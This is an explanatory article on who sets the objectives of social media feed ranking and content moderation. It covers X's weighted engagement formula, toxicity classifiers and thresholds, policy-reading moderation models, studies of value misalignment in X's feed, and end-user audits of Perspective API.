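# Letting domain experts and users write the objectives of social media feeds and content moderation

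## How do feed-ranking and moderation systems get their objectives?

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X shows to a user who opens the app. There are usually far more posts than anyone has time to read, so software picks a small share of them and puts them in order, which is called feed ranking. Software also does much of the work of content moderation, which means finding posts that break a platform's rules, or come close, and removing them, putting a warning in front of them or showing them to fewer people.

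Feed-ranking and moderation systems need an objective, which is something to maximise or minimise, written as a score, label or rule that a computer can apply. A computer cannot directly apply a reasonable aim like "show people posts they will be glad to have seen", so somebody has to replace it with a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure. One such proxy is the chance that a user will reply to a post. Engineers have usually chosen the proxy. The alternative is to give that choice to non-specialists, meaning people with no training in machine learning, such as social scientists, moderators and ordinary users.

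### Collecting, scoring and reordering posts

To build a feed, a platform collects candidate posts, scores each one for the user, and then adjusts the order for variety. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of academics and industry practitioners, puts a moderation step before these three, in which the platform removes posts that violate its policies.

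X is the easiest platform to describe in detail because it publishes its code. According to the notes to that code (X, 2026), one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the user's history of likes, replies and shares. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts. The remaining posts are then scored.

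After scoring, platforms re-rank the posts they have already selected, which means changing their order. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author so that one account cannot fill the screen. Meta says Facebook users are less likely to see several posts in a row from the same group or page. These adjustments involve a judgement about what is good for the user. Moehring and colleagues point out that a less varied feed may hold attention better today but wear people out over a year. Somebody has to decide how much attention to give up now to avoid that fatigue.

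### The score is a weighted sum

Most of a feed's objective sits in the scoring stage. A machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to take each of a fixed list of actions on this post. X's list of May 2026 had fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a number, the weight, and adds up the results:

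score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

X gives positive weights to actions it takes as a good sign and negative weights to actions such as blocking or reporting. It left the numbers out of its May release but added them on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) went through them in a Russian-language news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The table below applies five of those weights, with probabilities invented for illustration, to two posts from accounts that a user follows. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and post B is an angry remark about a politician.

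| Action | Weight | Probability, A | Contribution, A | Probability, B | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.003 | −0.130 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.00002 | −0.005 |
| **Score** | | | **0.094** | | **0.166** |

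The angry remark (post B) ranks first, even though the user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to dismiss it. If someone at the company cuts the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the photograph (post A) falls to 0.054 and the angry remark to 0.006, so the photograph ranks first. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because a person changed how much the company values a reply.

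The weights, including the −234 for reports, multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, not a count of past reports. X clarified this the day after the report weight came out, after some readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the score without a very large weight. Even with that weight, the report term is the smallest in the table.

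X also writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but people still set the list of actions and the weights. A feature here is an input, meaning a fact about the post or the user that an engineer once had to pick out by hand and that the model now works out from the user's history. Some platforms train a neural network to produce the whole score directly, without a visible sum. Even then, according to Moehring and colleagues, the platform first assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour by rule, and the network learns from those values. The platform still chooses what to value, but at an earlier step that is harder to see.

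Platforms adjust these weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, written when X was still called Twitter and had just published an earlier version of its formula. Mick, a user who reads every release of X's code, counted four changes to the "not interested" weight after August 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. They took it from −43.2 to −55.72, while the weight of a like rose to 0.708. Mick also found a term for whether a viewer finishes a video, with its weight set at zero, which means X can predict this behaviour but has so far chosen not to count it.

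The table lists only engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Engagement is an imperfect guide to what people value, and the formula doesn't have to use it. By Meta's account, Facebook combines more than 100 prediction models, and a few are meant to predict an opinion: whether the user would find a news article informative, or would say in a survey that a post was "worth your time". A term can also describe the post itself, such as how toxic or informative it is, regardless of who sees it. Moehring and colleagues list three sources for such a score: human raters, a model trained on human ratings, or a simple rule about, say, which website a link leads to. Non-specialists can contribute here because any number that someone can assign to each post can go into the sum.

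### Classifiers and thresholds

Moderation has relied mainly on classifiers, which are models that assign a label or score to a post. To build one, a developer gathers a large set of posts, writes instructions that define what to look for, and pays people to rate each post by those instructions. The developer then trains a model to reproduce the ratings, and the finished model can score posts that no one has rated. The wording of the instructions and the selection of raters therefore determine the objective, but people who use the finished classifier don't see either.

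The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. A website or researcher sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The service also scores threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity. The New York Times used it in its comment section, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied the API. It also notes that Jigsaw did not document who its raters were.

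A classifier's score leads to action only once somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. If 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, a classifier with a threshold of 0.9 might flag 50 comments, 45 of them abusive. That would remove five harmless comments and leave 55 abusive ones up. With a threshold of 0.6, the same classifier might flag 150 comments, 85 of them abusive, which would remove 65 harmless comments and leave 15 abusive ones up. The classifier's training doesn't determine which result is better. That depends on how bad it is to silence someone wrongly compared with leaving abuse in place, and members of a forum for bereaved parents may well judge this differently from members of a football forum.

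Hartmann and colleagues explain that Perspective's scores do not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how far raters agreed. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the comment is very toxic or that 80% of people would find it toxic. Jigsaw offered some guidance on thresholds but left the choice to each user, and researchers often did not report the one they chose.

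Classifier scores also affect ranking. Facebook shows a post lower in the feed if it predicts that the post is "problematic". X labels posts for spam, graphic violence, abuse and other things, and some of these labels keep a post out of recommendations to people who don't follow the author, while followers can still see it. A moderation rule about what counts as abuse can therefore also act as a negative term in the ranking of someone's feed.

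### Models that apply a written policy

A newer method eliminates most of the rating. The developer gives a language model a written policy and a post, and asks which label the policy requires. In October 2025 OpenAI released two models for this purpose that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company trained them to reason from whatever policy they receive and to label content under it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a group that builds open-source safety tools, calls the approach "bring-your-own-policy", meaning that the person running the model supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds.

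Rules are easier to change with a policy-reading model than with a trained classifier. Suppose a forum that bans insults decides to allow rude remarks about public officials. The developer of a trained classifier would need to write new instructions, collect new ratings of perhaps thousands of posts, and train the classifier again. If the forum uses a policy-reading model, a moderator can just add a sentence to the policy. This takes no machine-learning skill, which is a large part of why it has become practical for non-specialists to write objectives.

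The policy never covers every case. If it bans insults without saying whether sarcasm counts, the model will decide based on its training, so the company that trained it still influences the result. The method was also not the most accurate available at its release. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* cites OpenAI's admission in its report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of rated examples still did better on complex tasks. On OpenAI's own test with multiple policies, however, the larger of the two models scored 46.3%, ahead of 43.2% for GPT-5, the company's much bigger general model of the time. Those figures are more than a year old, and language models have improved a great deal since.

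### Who makes the choices now

The companies that run feed-ranking and moderation systems set their objectives. In Meta's description of Facebook's feed, the subject is almost always "we", as in "we" consider signals and "we" make predictions. Users get some controls, which change their own inputs to the ranking formula but not the formula itself. "Show more" temporarily raises the score of a post and of posts like it, "Show less" lowers it, and another setting adjusts how strongly Facebook demotes low-quality posts.

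There is another layer of objectives behind the formula. Shiffman, in *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, a talk for an association of current and former platform staff, describes how a company sets a few "top-line" metrics, and teams base their goals on those metrics and run experiments to improve them. TikTok's two key metrics, for example, are whether users come back and how long they stay. This layer matters to anyone who hopes to rewrite the formula, because a team rewarded for raising engagement may undo a change that lowers it, perhaps without meaning to. Shiffman calls this a real difficulty for people who try to make such changes from inside a company.

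Sometimes the decision comes from a company's owner. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

People at the platforms dispute that engagement is the only objective. In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, say that Instagram aims to create value for users and bars some sensational or misleading posts from recommendation however much engagement they attract. They write that Instagram judges what users value from surveys, research, users' activity and conversations with outside experts. This is a fair correction to cruder accounts, but Instagram still holds the authority because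 it decides which experts to ask and what to do with their answers.

### Kinds of non-specialist and degrees of involvement

Three groups of people might take over some of these choices. Each group knows different things, though one person can belong to all three. Domain experts are trained in the subject being judged, as a political scientist is in hostility between parties. Moderators know the rules from applying them to posts, including cases the rule writers did not foresee. Professional moderators also count as domain experts, while many other moderators are volunteers who run a single community. Affected users are the people whose posts or feeds the system acts on. They may know nothing about the rules, but they know what a joke meant among friends or what it was like to have a post removed.

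These groups can be involved to different degrees, the lightest of which is consultation. Facebook's surveys and Instagram's conversations with experts are consultation because the company chooses the question and decides how much the answer counts. Paid raters are in much the same position, because although they supply thousands of judgements, they apply a definition someone else wrote.

Reporting faults goes a step further, because outsiders choose what to complain about. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, gave this as the reason for publishing the ranking code. He wants outsiders to audit and criticise it, and says X will listen, though X would still design any fix.

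Non-specialists write the objective when their own definition, rule or weight goes into the system in a form it can apply. They can also write only part of it. For example, a political scientist might define one term in a feed's score while an engineer controls that term's weight. If the engineer sets the weight close to zero, the definition has almost no effect on the ranking.

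## Why not leave the objectives to the engineers?

Engineers know feed-ranking and moderation systems far better than a political scientist or a forum moderator does, so asking them to share or give up the choice of objective requires an argument. There are three, which people often conflate. The argument from non-neutrality is that every objective favours some values over others, so keeping the engineers' version is already a choice of values. The argument from knowledge is that people who live with a system know things about it that its builders do not. The argument from standing is that people affected by a system should have a say in it, whether or not they know more than the engineers.

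These arguments differ in whom they support. The argument from knowledge can favour a domain expert over an ordinary user, for instance on whether a medical claim is true. The argument from standing gives the expert no more say than anyone else whose feed the system ranks. The argument from non-neutrality, if it succeeds, shows only that the engineers' choice needs defending like any other, not who should choose instead.

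### No objective is free of values

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that every feed algorithm contains a view of what is good, whether or not anyone wrote it down. According to the paper, today's feeds mostly serve the individual user's sense of control, enjoyment and stimulation, because companies judge each change by whether people come back to the app more often. Somebody chose to put enjoyment, which is a reasonable thing to value, ahead of other values such as accurate information or civil argument between parties.

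An engineer could answer that a ranker trained on engagement has no values of its own, since it learns what each user likes from their behaviour. Researchers can test this by checking whether the posts a feed promotes match what its users say they care about.

### What X promotes and what its users value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran that test in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They studied 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants answered a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X selects and ranks.

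To measure values, the researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. According to *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people's priorities among these values predict behaviour as varied as cooperation and voting. The researchers then used a language model they had trained on human ratings to identify which values each post expressed. They also accounted for how often people disagree about what a post expresses.

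The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a participant followed and checked which ones For You promoted. Otherwise, a feed full of posts about tradition might only reflect the participant's choice to follow traditionalists. The comparison therefore leaves out posts that For You adds from accounts the participant doesn't follow.

X's For You feed favoured some values over others. In a regression where a positive coefficient means that posts expressing a value were more likely to be promoted, the coefficient was 0.133 for conservation, a cluster of values that covers tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe. It was 0.034 for openness to change, −0.036 for self-enhancement, and −0.054 for self-transcendence, which covers caring for others and protecting nature. X's formula has no term for tradition or caring, so a ranker can evidently favour values that have no term in its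 formula.

Epstein and colleagues then compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the feeds favoured them, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30 on average, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The posts that For You promoted from those accounts scored −0.15, which means they slightly favoured the values people ranked lower.

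That correlation is weak. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) opens by saying that X's algorithm learns what you hate and shows you more of it, which is a stronger claim than the correlation supports. But if the ranker had learned what people care about, the correlation should have been positive, and it wasn't.

The most likely reason is how X treats replies. The table gives the average correlation of participants' own values with the values in posts that For You promoted, and with the values in posts that participants liked, reposted or replied to.

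| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by For You | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply because they disagree. A formula that counts any predicted reply in a post's favor treats objections the same as friendly answers. If a Democrat argues with a post about border security, the ranker predicts more replies to such posts and shows the user more of them, which gives the user more to argue with. In the formula the company published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

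Epstein and colleagues offer this loop as an explanation and say that others still need to test whether it is the cause. Their analysis of participants' own engagement covered 961 events from 149 people. If the 6.8% share the paper gives for replies applies to these events, only about 65 were replies. The high weight on replies also doesn't prove that they dominate the score, because it partly makes up for their rarity, as the weight on reports does.

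The evidence for the gap between the parties is stronger than the evidence for its cause. A second study, whose analysis the researchers fixed in advance, again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) and a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike. X may also have more right-leaning material, and the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform did fit Republicans' values better. The amplification figures seem to describe the sample as a whole rather than each person's own feed. If so, part of the gap could arise even without a feedback loop, because a ranker that favours tradition and rules suits Republicans better.

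X has since changed the formula. According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, confirmed that angry replies had led the feed to show people more rage bait. Bier said that in July 2026 the company multiplied the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that rage bait then fell by an order of magnitude. If so, changing one weight removed most of the rage bait. The change addresses a complaint about X, but it also supports the argument that objectives are not neutral, because the earlier weight was also a choice.

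A tilt in the feed can also change people's opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted opinions towards more conservative positions. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so this result may not hold everywhere.

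### Do people want the posts that engagement selects?

Schwartz's values are very general, and someone who ranks caring above tradition may still enjoy posts about royal weddings. A more direct test is to ask people about the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 US users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

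The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. They also expressed more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 SD.

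Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than chronological ones. So ranking by engagement worked roughly as the engineers intended for most subjects but failed on politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would have seen no problem.

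Together, the two studies are strong evidence against the idea that an engagement-based ranker merely reflects its users. But they don't establish who should choose the objective instead, so a critic of the engineers still needs the arguments from knowledge or standing.

### People who live with a system know things its builders do not

Behaviour logs record what people did but not why. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The like could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants from industry and research, including staff from seven large platforms, and is the best public record of what platforms have learned from their own tests.

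Platforms have to guess what users want to see, which users can say directly. Teenagers interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (2026) described interacting with posts out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support someone, and then being shown more posts like those. If a girl comments on a friend's post about self-harm to ask if she is all right, the ranker receives a strong signal that she is interested in self-harm.

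In moderation, similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that harassment classifiers miss part of what users experience as harassment. Some of these misses are errors, but platforms and users also define harassment differently, and much depends on context. A rater who sees only the text "See you at school tomorrow" can't tell whether it is a harmless message from a friend or a threat from someone who has been bullying the reader for months.

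*The Missing Link* (2026) points out that clicks can't express a preference for a quality users can't see, such as whether somebody checked an article's facts. A reader may care a great deal about accuracy and still click on a false story that looks true. Domain experts, such as journalists or doctors, can sometimes tell true stories from false ones and write down how they do it.

Epstein and colleagues' data also show a limit to this argument. When asked which values they thought X's algorithm promoted, participants from both parties said the feed was mildly in line with their own, but for Democrats it clearly wasn't. People know why they replied to a post and how a message felt, but they can't see from one feed what the ranker does across thousands of posts, as engineers can. The argument from knowledge therefore supports giving non-specialists a part in the work, and it is strongest for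 judgements about single posts and their meaning. Audits that pool many users' observations can extend the argument beyond single posts.

### People who bear the consequences have a claim to a say

Even if engineers knew everything that users know, a person might still object to having no influence over a system that determines who reads their posts. Users' claim to a say doesn't depend on their being right. Tenants, similarly, might want a say in their building's rules even if the landlord is wise.

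Who writes the objectives matters more because changes to a feed affect users unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% can hide a change of 10% for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, are fine for most people but may seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. An engineer who watches the average will approve a change that most people enjoy a little. The person it harms can object only by using the app less, which barely moves the average.

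Some users can leave a platform they dislike, but they may lose touch with friends or lose an audience they need for work. Leaving also doesn't help people who never joined but are still affected, for example when rage bait makes an election nastier.

In an article for general readers, published in Fast Company Middle East as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, Epstein and several co-authors conclude that users should ideally have "a greater say" in the information they see. This is a moral claim, so their data can't prove it. It is also vague, since "a say" could mean a vote, a setting in the app or a place on a panel. And it gives no special right to social scientists who want to change how other people feel about politics. Their legitimacy is a separate problem.

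### Engineers know what can be measured and what people will game

Engineers can accept all three arguments and still object that non-specialists would write worse objectives. Reducing harassment, for example, requires a metric that still measures harassment after millions of people have reacted to it. Designing one is hard, and engineers have practice at it.

Wording alone can spoil a measurement. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, almost everyone answers 4 or 5, so asking whether a post was "worth your time" barely separates good posts from very good ones.

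People also game whatever the system counts. Users report or block posts they disagree with to push them down in other people's feeds, sometimes in coordinated groups. Some platforms now limit how much these signals count or score how trustworthy each user's signals are. If a newcomer proposed demoting every post with many reports, the rule would let the best-organised group on the platform suppress posts it disagrees with. Bernstein and colleagues, who favour new objectives, concede that any gap between a value and its proxy leaves room for gaming.

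The best reply is that engineers' own objectives fail in the same way. In 2019 an analysis inside Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. Facebook also once reweighted its feed to encourage conversation between friends, and according to Bernstein and colleagues this spread more misinformation. Engineers' main goal is to keep users for as long as possible, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate which weights would do that.

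Social scientists are also trained in measurement, and their textbooks cover the problems with survey wording described above. The objection is much stronger against ordinary users who have never designed a questionnaire. Even for them, it is a reason for engineers to point out when an objective won't achieve the user's aim, but little reason for engineers to choose the aim.

So the reply is a sound argument against leaving engineers in sole charge, but not against the more modest demand that they test every objective for loopholes before it goes live and be able to send it back if they find any.

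### Engagement is plentiful and it keeps users

Every scroll produces engagement data, but only a small fraction of users ever see a survey question. Platforms therefore predict most of the survey answers, but one platform at the workshop said its predictions typically correlated with users' real answers at only about 0.2. Settings don't make up for the missing answers either, because apart from following accounts, only a few per cent of users on most platforms use them.

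Engagement-based ranking also keeps people on the app. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Platforms have a reason beyond profit to care about this, since they can't show well-chosen posts to people who have left.

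Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that company leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to get more of it. Someone who returns for years presumably gets something from the app. This is the most respectable defence of the engineers' objective, since it replaces clicks, which are a poor target, with a better one.

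The chronological experiments don't show that engagement alone keeps users, because they compared a simple feed with each platform's full ranking system, which already included many terms besides engagement, such as scores for quality. Platforms' tests of those other terms suggest that engagement alone doesn't keep users. Facebook gave one group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month, these users were slightly more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered within three months and rose above that of a comparison group.

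Platforms mostly run short tests, which would have led to the wrong decision in both cases. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms never run a test that lasts longer than a business quarter. Companies also often reward staff for engagement, so engineers may be aiming at retention while measuring something else.

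The other reply is that surveys can improve retention too. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries to a question about how likely people were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model that had each user's history predicted whether they would return the next day with 78% accuracy, and adding their survey answer raised this to 83%. The team then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust a live video feed for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%.

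The gains in use are tiny, and 14 days is a short test by the standard just described. The choice of question matters even more here, because only the question closest to what the company already wanted to know worked. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked whether a video was worth the person's time and whether it matched their interests, but neither answer significantly improved the prediction. The study shows that asking people is practical at scale, but Meta's staff still wrote the objective.

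These replies rebut the claim that engagement must be the main part of the objective, because other terms can be added to it and can even help retention. They don't cover the case where people value an objective but use the app less because of it. Bernstein and colleagues report that Facebook tried demoting posts that users had judged "bad for the world" and cancelled the change because people then used Facebook less, so a better survey would not have changed the decision.

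### Behaviour may be more reliable than what people say

Economists have traditionally trusted what people's choices imply they want (revealed preferences) over what people say they want (stated preferences). Saying you want something doesn't commit you to choosing it, and people like to give answers that make them look good. Someone may ask for documentaries but watch football every night, and a feed built from their answers would fill up with documentaries they don't watch.

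*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) tests this by comparing the interests that readers of personalised news listed with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among their listed interests, but shuffling the lists between users still gave 62%. The paper also measures the overlap between each user's list and their clicks, as the number of categories that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. People's stated interests do contain information, but they leave out most of the variety in what people read.

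This test judges stated preferences by how well they match clicks, which assumes that clicks show what people really want. Defenders of stated preferences dispute that assumption. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a person who wants calm music while working. The length of a listening session depends on impulse, and the platform earns more from longer sessions, so the system may learn to play whatever keeps the person listening. Their behaviour is good evidence of their impulses but poor evidence of what they wanted to hear while working. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) easily made the same distinction, separating the news that draws engagement from the news they thought a good feed should put first.

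However, people who are asked what they want to see may choose a feed that flatters them. Milli and colleagues built each participant a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The pool was tiny and Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked half of it, so a larger pool might have included civil opponents whom people were happy to read.

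The counterargument therefore refutes the idea that behaviour shows what people truly want, and Epstein's finding on replies is the clearest reason. It doesn't show that stated preferences are enough on their own, but few of their defenders think they are. Bernstein, in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), asks only that people's values inform platforms as much as engagement does.

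### Experts bring their own politics

Experts could choose the objectives if users flatter themselves, but experts have opinions too. A political scientist defining hostility between parties may count the other side's slogans as hostile and their own side's as plain speaking. Demoting probable misinformation can also demote sources that part of the public trusts, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge, and it isn't obvious that this is good for democracy. An engineer who maximises replies is at least not taking a side in the argument.

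The gap between Democrats and Republicans on X shows that engineers can produce biased results without intending to. But that only makes their objectives no better than those written by experts or users, and an objector could reasonably prefer an unplanned bias to a deliberate one.

A better reason to involve experts is that they usually write their definitions down, so other people can dispute them. Bernstein and colleagues print instructions for a language model that rates a post's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. A post that merely contains emotion or exaggeration gets a 2. Anyone who thinks this is unfair to heated but peaceful speech can point to the line and ask for a change. A careful reader can also see that a calm, polite call for violence fits none of the three ratings. It is much harder to find where a formula based on replies and likes came to favour tradition over caring.

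The advantage disappears if the people in charge hide their reasons. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. The reply holds only for definitions that are public and open to challenge, and even then it doesn't justify letting experts impose them.

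### Can a feed improve on several values at once?

Bernstein and colleagues doubt the assumption, common in this dispute, that more of one value means less of another. In Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of their commentary, they say they believe there is "substantial slack in the system". They mean that today's feeds fall short of the Pareto frontier, the set of feeds that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another. If they are right, a redesign could make feeds both more enjoyable and less hostile. They think the slack exists because platforms have never modelled most of the values concerned and so have never looked for the easy improvements.

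This is a reasonable guess, but the commentary offers little evidence for it. Its only experimental support comes from online studies by Chenyan Jia and colleagues, in which feeds that took account of democratic attitudes reduced partisan animosity compared with engagement-based feeds. The results the commentary reports concern only one value. To support the larger claim, researchers would have to measure several values and show that none got worse.

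Later work comes closer. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* describes a test on the social network Bluesky in which a feed designed by researchers reduced divisive content and increased people's enjoyment. Bakhshi and colleagues' trial at Meta also slightly improved retention, engagement and quality together.

Milli and colleagues show most clearly where slack could come from. Their participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like a given one, which left many ties. The researchers broke these ties at random in the feed described above, but in another version they put the less hostile tweet first. This greatly reduced hostile content compared with both Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, and it didn't show people more of their own side. Judging by their answers, participants lost nothing, since they had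 wanted the tied tweets equally. A finer scale would have produced fewer ties, and then reducing hostility would sometimes have meant dropping a tweet the person preferred.

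## What do users and moderators notice that developers miss?

If people who use a system know things its builders don't, ordinary users who examine a classifier should find faults that developers and outside experts have missed. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *End-User Audits* on Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. An audit is a systematic check of what a system does. Outside auditors usually feed it many inputs and look for patterns in the results. Experts had already audited Perspective, so the researchers could compare users' findings with the experts'.

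### How an end-user audit works

Experts can test only for faults they have thought of. A user may suspect that a classifier treats comments about her religion unfairly, but two or three bad examples won't persuade a developer that there is a pattern. To show a pattern, she would have to rate thousands of comments herself. Lam and colleagues built a web tool, IndieLabel, that predicts most of those ratings for her.

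A participant starts by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range of toxicity, with extra ones from near the line between toxic and acceptable, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

IndieLabel then predicts how the participant would rate a much larger set of comments. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. In the simplest version, the prediction is an average of many other people's ratings, weighted by how similar each person's judgements are to the participant's. Suppose the participant has agreed closely with rater A and only slightly with rater B, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If A rated a new comment 5 and B rated it 2, the prediction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. IndieLabel makes its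 predictions with a model that takes about 30 seconds to train.

Next, the participant picks a topic from a menu or types in a set of words, such as a group of related insults. IndieLabel charts the comments on that topic and marks where Perspective's score agrees or disagrees with the predicted rating. The chart may suggest that Perspective misses something, if it gives low scores to comments the participant would probably call extremely toxic, or that it flags too much, if it gives high scores to comments they would probably accept. The participant reads the comments, selects examples, and writes notes on why they are or aren't toxic. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developers.

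IndieLabel takes a person's ratings as the standard and looks for places where the classifier differs from them, whereas most tests treat the classifier's output as the standard and ask people whether they agree with it.

The audit's weak point is that the chart compares Perspective with a prediction of the participant's opinion, and 20 ratings are not many to base a prediction on. The participant can catch some errors by reading the comments before reporting them. But if the model wrongly predicts that the participant would agree with Perspective, the comment never appears as a disagreement and the error stays hidden. Collaborative filtering is also likely to do worst for people with unusual views, since it has few similar raters to draw on. A member of a small community may therefore get the least accurate predictions, although that person's knowledge is the main reason for running the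 audit.

### What 17 people found in Perspective

Lam and colleagues gave IndieLabel to 17 people without technical training. The participants independently found problems that formal audits had already identified, as well as faults that had received less attention. Perspective gave low scores to veiled hate, which demeans a group without using an obviously hateful word, and high scores to slurs that members of the insulted group have reclaimed for use among themselves. Some participants also found that Perspective flagged too many comments on sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault.

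Perspective made both mistakes because it relied too much on vocabulary. A scorer like this can miss a polite sentence that ranks people's worth by skin colour because none of its words look abusive, and can flag a gay man's joke to a friend because it contains a word that is usually abusive. In the worst case, a forum that relies on such scores leaves up an attack on a group and removes the group's conversation about the attack.

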